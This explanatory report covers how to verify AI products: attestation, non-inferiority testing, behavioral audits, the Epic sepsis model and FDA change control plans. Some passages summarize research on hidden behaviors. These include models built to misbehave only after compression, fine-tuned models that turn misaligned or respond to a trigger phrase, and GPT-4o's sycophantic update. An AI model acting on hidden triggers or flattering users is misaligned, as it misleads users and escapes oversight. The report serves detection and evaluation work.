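Hardware attestation provides evidence about the machine itself, using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter through software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The measurement works like a fingerprint of the files, so it changes if the software changes. A customer can check the signature before sending any data. On recent Nvidia systems, the check covers both the main processor and the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations.

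According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU's own report shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU running in its confidential mode, but not which model it is running. Identifying the model also requires the protected software to check the weights as it loads them, and the provider to publish the expected measurements of the software and the weights. The customer also needs to know that its requests go to the machine that produced the report.

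When all of this is in place, attestation can detect changes that the statistical tests miss. Compressing a model to 8 bits or swapping in the previous release changes the weights file, however similar the answers are. Customers can calculate the expected measurement of an open-weight model from the public files. For a closed model, they can only learn whether the weights match those the provider measured earlier, which is still useful if the provider took that measurement when the model was validated.

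The customer has to trust the manufacturer and, to some extent, the cloud company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that designers built these environments to resist software attacks and gave up some protection against physical attacks to keep them fast. The company that houses the machines must therefore keep them physically secure.

The provider also has to agree to all this. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted models and found no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that customers could adopt on their own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trend toward environments that slow the work down very little, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. A provider that is cutting corners has little reason to volunteer, so a buyer who wants attestation will usually have to make it a condition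 of purchase.

A provider can also supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the calculation correctly, so the customer need not trust special hardware. *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the proofs must add little overhead and must not reveal the provider's model. It also points out that providers charge by the token and could overstate how many they used. Tests on answers cannot detect this because the text would be the same.

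### The right model may still be wrong for the job

Three of the shadow endpoints that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested were sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three passed the fingerprint test. On questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Google's own endpoint answered 83.82% correctly, while the three resold ones averaged about 37%. The researchers suspect that the sellers were running the real model but had turned off or cut back its step-by-step reasoning before answering, which costs money to run.

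Gao's test found no difference on competition mathematics for any of the same three endpoints, but it found one on graduate-level science questions for two of them. A buyer who had tested only with mathematics problems would have accepted all three. Prompts that resemble the buyer's own work are more likely to reveal a difference that matters, although a statistical difference doesn't show which answers are better.

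Even a perfect match supports only a claim about the model, which is one component of the product. Suppose a vendor proves that its urgent-message assistant runs the model that did well on the licensing exam. The exam did not include hurried messages from patients, so the hospital still has to run the whole product on a sample of its own messages and count the urgent ones the product misses.

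## Testing whether a different product performs as well

Brainomix doesn't claim to run Viz LVO's model, so testing whether the two models are identical can't show whether Brainomix's tool misses more strokes than Viz LVO. Finding that out requires comparing the two tools directly.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose a seller tries two stroke tools on separate sets of 50 strokes. The validated tool finds 45 and the new one finds 40. This difference is not statistically significant by the usual test, so the seller advertises that the tools perform equally well. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the new tool being 24 percentage points worse to it being 4 points better.

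An ordinary significance test assumes that the products perform equally and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small test rarely provides enough evidence to reject it, so a seller can make the products appear equal by testing fewer cases. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that a non-significant result is as consistent with a weak test as with equal products.

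The same caution applies to rankings of AI models. Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, in *evalci*. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant. This is a good reason not to call either model in those pairs better, but it doesn't show that one could replace the other.

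### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the new product is worse by at least the margin unless the data rule that out.

The tester first writes down the margin, Δ. After running both products, the tester subtracts the reference product's score from the new product's and calculates the 95% confidence interval for the difference. The new product passes only if the whole interval lies above −Δ. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −1.5 to +0.9 passes and one from −2.6 to +1.0 fails. According to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), this rule limits the chance of a false pass to 2.5%. A test of equivalence also requires the interval to lie below +Δ, but software buyers seldom mind if a product is better.

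A product can pass a non-inferiority test even if it is almost certainly worse. If the lower limit is −2, a confidence interval from −1.8 to −0.2 for the difference in performance passes, although all of it is below zero. The FDA's guidance for drug makers, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), includes such a result and says that a successful trial will only rarely justify calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar".

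If each product gets its own group of cases, the number of cases needed is

*n* per group = (*z*α + *z*β)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / Δ².

Here *p* is the accuracy expected of both products, *z*α reflects the accepted risk of a false pass, and *z*β reflects the power, which is the chance that an equally good product passes. For a 2.5% risk and 80% power, *z*α is 1.96 and *z*β is 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. If *p* is 90%, then 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.18, and a 2-point margin requires 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.02², or about 3,530 cases per group.

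| Margin | Cases per product | People to screen per product if 1 in 100 has the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,130 | 1,413,000 |
| 2 points | 3,530 | 353,000 |
| 5 points | 565 | 56,500 |
| 10 points | 141 | 14,100 |

The last column applies when the score is sensitivity, because sensitivity is measured only in people who have the disease. Brainomix's 140 strokes, compared with another 140 for Viz LVO, would have been about enough for a 10-point margin.

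These figures assume the products are truly equal. If the new one is actually 1 point worse, the test needs about 14,700 cases per group to give it an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. The maker of a slightly weaker product therefore has a strong reason to prefer a wider margin.

### Running both products on the same cases

Testers can save many cases by giving both products the same ones. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, don't separate them, so the uncertainty comes from the cases on which they disagree. If *d* is the share of those cases and the products are equally accurate overall, the number needed is about

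(*z*α + *z*β)² × *d* / Δ².

If two tools with 90% accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 18% of cases (*d* = 0.18). A 2-point margin would then need a total of 3,530 cases, half as many as testing the tools on two separate groups would need. But two stroke tools will probably miss many of the same faint blockages. If they disagree on only 6% of cases, about 1,180 are enough. If they disagreed on 10% of strokes, Brainomix's 140 strokes would support a margin of about 7.5 points, which is narrower than 10 but still wide for a stroke alert.

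*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* used this design to compare software with clinicians. The software and the clinicians interpreted the same heart recordings, an expert panel supplied the correct answers, and the researchers set a 5-point margin in advance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares decision models on the same items, gives 2 points as the smallest margin its paired comparisons could support.

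Google's test of its mammography software shows how large such a study can become. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the software on mammograms from 115,973 British women and compared it with the first radiology reader of each mammogram. They followed the women's records for 39 months to find cancers that everyone had missed, for a total of 2,001 cancers. The software found 54.1% of them and the first readers 43.7%. Its specificity was lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, but within the 5-point margin the researchers had set.

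The simple formulas can give overly optimistic results. Several scans from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a version of the test for such clustered data. Chandrahas notes that one language model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the advertised gap between two models.

Careless work also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because errors tend to hide differences between products, which would count against a study trying to find one. If one in ten of the yes-or-no reference answers is wrong at random, a real 5-point gap between two tools shrinks to 4 points. A test made up of obvious strokes would also hide a difference, since a poor tool and a good one would both find nearly all of them. The FDA therefore expects evidence that a non-inferiority drug trial could have detected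 a difference. Buyers can check their own test by including a product known to be weaker and seeing whether it fails.

### Auditing a hosted model with a tolerance

Repeating a test with thousands of cases every month is impractical. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a less demanding check for an auditor with only API access to a model, such as a regulator that has certified an earlier version. The test measures one kind of behavior, rather than any difference in the text as Gao's does, and ignores changes smaller than a tolerance, ε, that the auditor chooses.

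The auditor needs a scoring function, a program that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. The validated model and the current one answer the same prompts. A small neural network, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, learns to tell the two models apart. The auditor then bets, in effect, that the network will succeed on the next prompt. The pot starts at 1, and after each prompt the auditor multiplies it by

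(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e^ε,

where *b* and *b*′ are the scores of the validated and the current model, and φ is the network's output for a score. Dividing by e^ε cancels whatever the auditor could expect to win from a difference within the tolerance. If the models differ by no more than that, the chance that the pot ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor reports a change when it does. If a real difference adds about 3% per prompt, the pot gets there in roughly 100 prompts. The auditor can look at the result after every prompt without causing more false alarms.

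Richter and colleagues first tried the test with no tolerance, on copies of three open-weight models with the safety training removed. Within 2,000 prompts, it detected even the least altered copies of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, with false alarms below 5%. They then set the tolerance at the difference that a harmless change in sampling settings would cause. With 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained further on unrelated tasks. That training had made the model more toxic on average. The test detected changes less often as they raised the tolerance toward the true size of the change.

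In another trial, they replaced Llama 3 with a multilingual model, Aya-23-8B, and scored translations. The test detected the change in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. Aya's translations were much better, so an alarm doesn't always mean a model has become worse.

An audit that raises no alarm is weaker evidence than a passed non-inferiority test. The audit assumes that the model is within the tolerance, so getting no alarm after a few prompts is another form of "no significant difference". The audit can also miss a change that appears only in response to a rare trigger. It works only for behaviors that a program can score, and researchers don't yet have good scores for some of the most worrying ones, such as deception. Richter and colleagues recommend the audit as a screening step for deciding when to run a full evaluation, and it seems well suited to that.

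### How a passed test can mislead

Even a large, careful test with a strict margin can mislead if the model has already seen the questions. The text used to train a language model may include published tests and their answers, a problem called benchmark contamination. Suppose a model could answer 75% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 80%, and the extra 5 points could bring it within a margin it should have missed. Adding more public questions doesn't help if the model has seen those as well.

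A milder form occurs when developers train on questions like those in the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Companies with models on the site receive some of the questions and votes. The researchers more than doubled a model's win rate on a test built from Arena questions by adding this data to its training. The hospital can avoid both problems by using its own cases, as long as neither vendor has seen them and nobody has put them online.

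The version that did well may also differ from the one on sale. Meta submitted an "experimental chat" variant of its Llama 4 Maverick model to the Arena. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes the criticism that followed when people learned that the public release was different. The Arena changed its policies as a result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested there before the Llama 4 release.

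Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. If a company tests ten versions that are each 90% accurate, each on a different set of 500 cases, the best will typically score about 92% by luck alone. A buyer should ask how many versions the seller tested, and run the test on the endpoint the buyer will use.

Averages can hide a problem in one group of patients. In Google's study, the software recalled 6.5% of women for further checks overall. Among the 4,692 women imaged on one newer model of mammography machine, it recalled 10.9%. A clinic with only that machine would get many more recalls than it would expect from the overall rate.

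Kelly and colleagues also checked the 5-point margin in many subgroups, and the software's sensitivity failed to meet it in two. One was women of mixed ethnicity, a group of only 1,132, of whom perhaps 20 had cancer. For them, the software was 4.8 points worse than the first reader, with an interval from 16 points worse to no difference. The other was women in one band of a deprivation index, for whom the software was 7 points better, but the interval extended to 10 points worse. These failures mean that we don't know how the software performs for these women, just as we don't know for any subgroup that a seller leaves out.

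Finally, the test data may differ from the buyer's. When Kelly and colleagues ran the software at 12 London sites in 2023, without affecting anyone's care, they used an alert threshold based on images from about 2016. The software recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The researchers changed the threshold after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software still ranked images by risk as well as before, so a test of its ranking alone would have missed the problem.

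Buyers often lack the correct answers for their own cases, at least at first. The method in *Suitability Filter* (2025) estimates how likely a classifier is to be right on each case, then uses a non-inferiority test to compare the estimates for the buyer's data with those for the original test data. This is an easy early check, but it works only if the estimates stay reliable on unfamiliar cases, so it can't replace testing on a sample with known answers.

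### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. In its information sheet, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

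Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model flagged 18% of admissions but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. An alert could most help patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, and the model flagged 183 of them.

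Epic's numbers were real, but they depended on how it defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official American ones and excluded scores from after doctors had intervened.

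Epic replied that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis. The threshold can explain extra false alarms, but it can't explain the drop in AUC to 0.63, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

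Later evaluations found similarly weak performance at other hospitals. A 2023 study of nine hospitals found AUCs between 0.54 and 0.72, and the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of the company's figures, but its model for patients whose condition is getting worse scored 0.79, close to the company's 0.80.

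Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version was better at every site, and its results were broadly in line with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86.

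A hospital could not copy another's alert setting. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory in Atlanta could set it at 37. At Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed more cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at these settings had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also had to leave out up to 30% of the sepsis cases at a site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

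All four systems had trained the model on their own patients first, so the results don't cover a hospital that uses it as supplied. The researchers also defined sepsis the same way Epic had when training the new version, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. A hospital that defines sepsis differently may get worse results, as Michigan did in 2021.

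### Who should set the margin

The margin sets how much extra harm a buyer is willing to risk, so the people who would suffer that harm or be responsible for it should choose the margin. Suppose a hospital treats 300 large-vessel strokes a year. With a 5-point margin on sensitivity, it accepts the risk of up to 15 more missed strokes a year. With a 2-point margin, it accepts the risk of up to six. Stroke doctors and patients can judge whether a lower price or an easier installation is worth that risk. The EMA recommends consulting both experts and patients, particularly when there is little clinical evidence.

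Drug regulators also cap the margin at the reference drug's whole benefit over no treatment, because with a larger margin a new drug could pass without doing anything. The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, prevented at least 2.1 deaths per 100 patients. Reteplase had to keep at least half of that benefit, so the margin was 1.05 extra deaths per 100.

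Similarly, if doctors alone find 85% of strokes and the validated tool raises that to 90%, a 5-point margin would allow a product that doesn't help doctors find any more strokes. Few buyers can calculate how large a margin is acceptable, though, because hardly anyone has measured how much the validated AI devices help patients.

Passing the test is weak evidence if the seller chose the margin, because the seller benefits from a wide one. In the example above, widening the margin from 2 points to 5 cuts the test from 3,530 cases per product to 565 and makes it easier for a worse product to pass. A seller that has already seen some results can pick a margin just wide enough for its product to pass. The EMA discourages setting or changing margins after seeing results, and says a company that can't run a large enough trial should admit it instead of choosing an "achievable" margin. It also rejects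 wider margins based on advantages that a company only assumes its drug will have. By that standard, a seller's promise that its tool will save staff time would not justify a larger loss of accuracy.

Outside experts rarely set the margin even in medicine. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found that 54% gave no reason for the margin and only 4% cited a group of independent experts. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* covers 88 trials, most of them of devices. The typical margin allowed the risk of a bad outcome to rise by 40% to 50%, and 72 of the trials claimed non-inferiority. Some of the new treatments were no doubt as good as the old ones, but with margins that wide, a buyer can't tell which ones from a pass alone.

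AI developers have begun to borrow these numbers. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends the margin in its test of a detection model by comparing it with margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 points from three drug trials. The trials concerned blood clots, childhood pneumonia and HIV, and their margins differ because the diseases and treatments differ. None of these margins shows how many errors the users of a detection model can tolerate.

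A seller can still run the test, as long as the buyer can apply its own margin. The seller therefore needs to publish four counts for each important group of patients: the cases that both products got right, those that only the first got right, those that only the second got right, and those that both got wrong. The hospital's stroke doctors can set their margin before opening the file, calculate the interval from the counts, and see whether it passes.

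## When a validated product is updated, fine-tuned or compressed

Even a strict comparison covers only the versions tested. Vendors retrain models on new data, compress them to save money and fine-tune them for particular customers, and often still cite the original test. How much of that test still applies depends on how the change affected the model's answers, which is hard to predict from a description of the change.

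### Compression

Compression usually reduces average accuracy only slightly. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2025), Kurtic, Marques and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format was essentially as accurate as the 16-bit original. Another lost 1% to 3% in accuracy when well tuned, and a version with 4-bit weights did about as well as the second format. Several of the researchers worked for a company that specialized in running compressed models, but the results are consistent with Zhu and colleagues' difficulty detecting an 8-bit version of Gemma.

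A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers change. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and its compressed version gets 890. The compressed version may have lost ten correct answers and gained none, or lost 65 and gained 55. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) called such reversals "flips" in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* and found them common even when accuracy barely moved. If the 65 lost answers were mostly about one group of patients, overall accuracy would not show it.

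How often the two versions disagree also affects how many cases are needed to test a change. For a 2-point margin, about 390 cases are enough if the versions disagree on 2% of cases, but about 2,360 are needed if they disagree on 12%. A vendor that has changed very little can therefore show this with a small test, so a buyer should be suspicious if a vendor calls a change minor but won't test it.

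Compression can also bring out deliberately hidden behavior. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues prepared models that behaved normally at full precision but badly after a user compressed them into GGUF, a popular file format for running models on ordinary computers. In one test, compression raised the rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points. A safety test on the full-precision model could not have found this hidden behavior, although an honest vendor's model will not contain it.

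### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change behavior far outside the task it is meant to improve. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect was weaker in most of the other models they tried.

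When the researchers trained a model on similar code that the user had requested for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The effect therefore depended on more than the code itself, and a vendor checking only the code's quality would have missed the difference. The researchers also trained a version that gave such answers only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests without the phrase would have found almost nothing.

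Few vendors would train a product on insecure code, but harmless data can weaken safety training too. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used set of ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to about 30%. In 2025, Richter and colleagues found that training Llama 3 on unrelated tasks made it more toxic on average. These are laboratory results on a few models, and a careful developer can add safety examples to the training data. They are still a good reason to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, even if the new data look harmless.

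Retraining can also make a product much better, as Epic's second sepsis model showed. Researchers could attribute the improvement to the new model because they ran both versions on the same patients. A comparison of results from different years would also have reflected changes in the patients or in how doctors treated them.

### Changes nobody announced

Customers of a hosted model may not know that anything has changed. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic later described three faults behind this in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English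 questions. The third, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, could make the model skip the most likely next word.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and nothing in its account suggests that it meant to save money. Its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Checking the weights would not have revealed the faults, which lay in the systems around the model. Customers would also have struggled to find the first fault by sampling answers. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, even if half of the affected answers were recognizably odd, a customer would have needed about 750 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

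In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its release checks did not include a test for flattery. The good evaluation scores would have reassured a hospital whose patient assistant ran on GPT-4o, even though the assistant had changed.

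### How the FDA authorizes changes in advance

Medical device makers need a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) already covers it. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA explained what it expects from AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025.

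A plan has three parts. The description of modifications states which changes the maker intends to make and why, how often updates will come, and whether every customer will get the same ones. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with the passing scores fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests address those risks.

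Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from new scanner models, and improving results for a group of patients that the original data covered poorly. The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA thinks it should generally keep the same indications too. The agency gives hypothetical examples of changes that do and don't qualify.

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
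|---|---|---|
| Software that warns of instability in intensive care patients | Retraining to cut false alarms without losing more sensitivity than a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyzes photos of skin lesions | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Using heat-sensing cameras, or selling a version to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

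In the intensive care example, the new model was no less sensitive than the old one and could also make predictions. The maker still needed another submission because the plan included no method for testing predictions. In the ventilator example, the change was on the list, but the maker couldn't test it as promised. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the guidance. If a maker departs from its plan, its device can become illegal to sell.

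The intensive care software has to stay within the margin of the original device, not the latest version. The FDA also suggests that makers explain how they will compare an update with earlier validated versions, including the first, and how they will ensure that a gain in sensitivity doesn't come with too large a loss of specificity. Feng and colleagues' simulated updates drifted without these safeguards. The U.S. Code similarly protects other companies' comparisons, because only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan, can be a predicate. But if the maker later gets a new clearance for the updated device, that version can become a predicate, and the chain of comparisons can continue from there.

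Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has already had an update under its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data were not used in training. The developers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The fixed targets guard against a gradual decline over many updates, and the subgroup comparison guards against losses that would not show up in the overall results.

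The system's weakness is that outsiders have limited access to the test results. The FDA approves the test in advance, but the maker runs it, decides whether the update has passed and keeps the records. The FDA does not plan to review the results again, even when the maker next applies for a clearance. It recommends but does not require that the label describe each change and the device's current performance. A hospital gets a much better promise than it would from the seller of a hosted chatbot, but it may have to ask the maker for evidence that the promise was kept.

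### Few makers have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, May 2026), identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The FDA authorized the first of these 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

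The researchers called the low number a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that companies with different levels of experience had gotten plans authorized, and concluded that some other barrier must be holding makers back, though they could not say what it was. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the final guidance came out only in December 2024, near the end of the second of the three years. Some makers may also see no need to update their products, or may prefer not to commit to a particular test so early.

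Of the 43 devices with plans, 90% had a reported list of changes and 83% a protocol for testing them, but only 74% had a reported method for telling users about updates. For the other 11 or so, a hospital could not tell from the reported plan how it would learn of an update. Among the devices with a reported method, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, which busy radiologists may not reread. A third used messages in the software, and 18% used release notes. Just over half used more than one method.

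### Harrison.ai asks for an exemption

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes software for reading X-rays and CT scans, sought much more freedom than a PCCP gives. In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on its behalf to exempt some radiology software from the 510(k) requirement. The Federal Register (2025) lists four types of software for detection, diagnosis or triage. Under the proposal, a company with one clearance for a triage tool could launch other triage tools without a review. A company with a clearance for any of the other three types could launch products of all three types without a review, but not triage tools.

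In exchange, companies would monitor their products after sale, publish more information about them and sell only to sites that trained their staff. The existing rules on quality control and injury reports would still apply. Harrison.ai estimated in *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* (2025) that the affected device types made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list.

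The company mainly complained of delay, calling the American process "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", as quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Its software can look for hundreds of findings on a chest X-ray and other scans, but the FDA reviews findings more or less one by one. The company said in its petition that manufacturers therefore often cut their products down for the American market, as Carey reported in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Moving some of the testing to after the sale would let companies test many findings together, which the company considered closer to how radiologists work.

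This argument has some merit, because a radiologist looks at the whole image, and tools that each check for one disease can leave a doctor with a dozen separate programs. Another vendor, Lunit, told the FDA that repeating the process for every small update or new type of lesion added little safety. But these are different kinds of change. A small update to a cleared product can go into a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), while a new type of lesion needs its own evidence because the earlier test did not include it.

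### What the radiologists said

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It objected mainly to the assumption that a company that has done well once will do well again. A model trained on mammograms may be no good at finding lung nodules, since the patients, images and typical errors differ. The society also worried that some failures would go unnoticed, because a device that misses a tumor can appear to be working normally. It wanted the FDA to require change control plans and to give hospitals detailed version histories and long-term access to old versions for comparison.

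The American College of Radiology (2026) reported its members' concern that the exemption would leave hospitals to take over checking devices without being paid for it. Large institutions might manage, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. The college also noted that the exemption would end the public 510(k) summaries for these products, which are the main source of information for prospective buyers. In case the FDA granted the exemption, the college asked for a public summary of each device and independent monitoring through a national registry.

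Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. Opponents included patient groups; the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems; and RevealDx, a vendor that had just had a product cleared and might have benefited from the exemption. Two other vendors, Lunit and Quibim, supported the petition.

### The FDA's refusal

The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. By law, the petition would have counted as granted if the agency had not answered within 180 days, by around April 20. Carey explains the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

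The FDA's central point was that a clearance is a finding about one device compared with one predicate. It doesn't show that the company's methods will suit its next product, or that the company will use the same methods again. Testers have to collect the right images, decide how many they need and settle what counts as a correct answer, and those choices differ by disease. Even two products for the same disease may need different tests, because one may have to find suspicious spots while the other scores spots a doctor has already marked.

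As evidence, the agency pointed to all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software. It had put every one of them on hold, pausing the review until the company supplied more information, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a similar device on the market.

The FDA also rejected the petition's argument that radiologists would catch a device's mistakes by looking at the images. One of the criteria for an exemption is that users can readily detect harmful changes before they cause injury. But on a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether an alert is right without a biopsy. A missed cancer is even harder to spot, because nobody takes a biopsy when neither the doctor nor the software has seen anything. Google's researchers found such cancers only by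 following women's records for years.

Finally, the company would have judged for itself how risky its product was and how much monitoring it needed. The petition gave the FDA no way to assess these individual plans. The agency suggested using PCCPs to achieve some of the petition's aims.

### The company's answer

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai said the petition had at least put the problem on the public record. It welcomed the suggestion of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) but said that, as the FDA now runs them, they do not solve the core problem. The company is largely right, because a plan generally can't extend a device to a new disease. A company with clearance for a dozen findings therefore can't use one to add fifty more.

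Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion from the FDA's figure on holds. It suggested that if every application runs into trouble, even those from experienced companies, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. It wants the FDA to rely less on studies in which many radiologists read many scans with and without the software, and more on tests of the software alone. It also wants the FDA to accept more data from abroad, count time saved as a benefit, and record how often companies remove findings from a product during review.

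The figure on holds can't settle the dispute, because all of these devices eventually got clearance and Carey doesn't say what the companies changed to get it. The reviews protected patients if the companies corrected flawed tests or dropped findings that the software handled badly, but mostly caused delay if the companies only reformatted their results. The figure also covers only one product code. Still, it is evidence against the petition's premise, because if a previous clearance made a company's next application reliable, at least some of the experienced companies should have passed without a hold.

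Although its petition failed, the company now has nine clearances, one more than when it applied. In November 2026 the FDA gave its software for drafting radiology reports a "breakthrough" designation, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) process in 2025, so companies can clearly get through the process, at least with narrow products.

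### A maker's record and a product's evidence

A PCCP and the exemption that Harrison.ai wanted both let a company release software without a new review. Under a PCCP, the updated product has a predecessor that does the same job, so the maker already has a score to beat, a way of deciding which answers are correct, and a test that the FDA has accepted. A company using the exemption to enter a new area has none of these and relies on its reputation.

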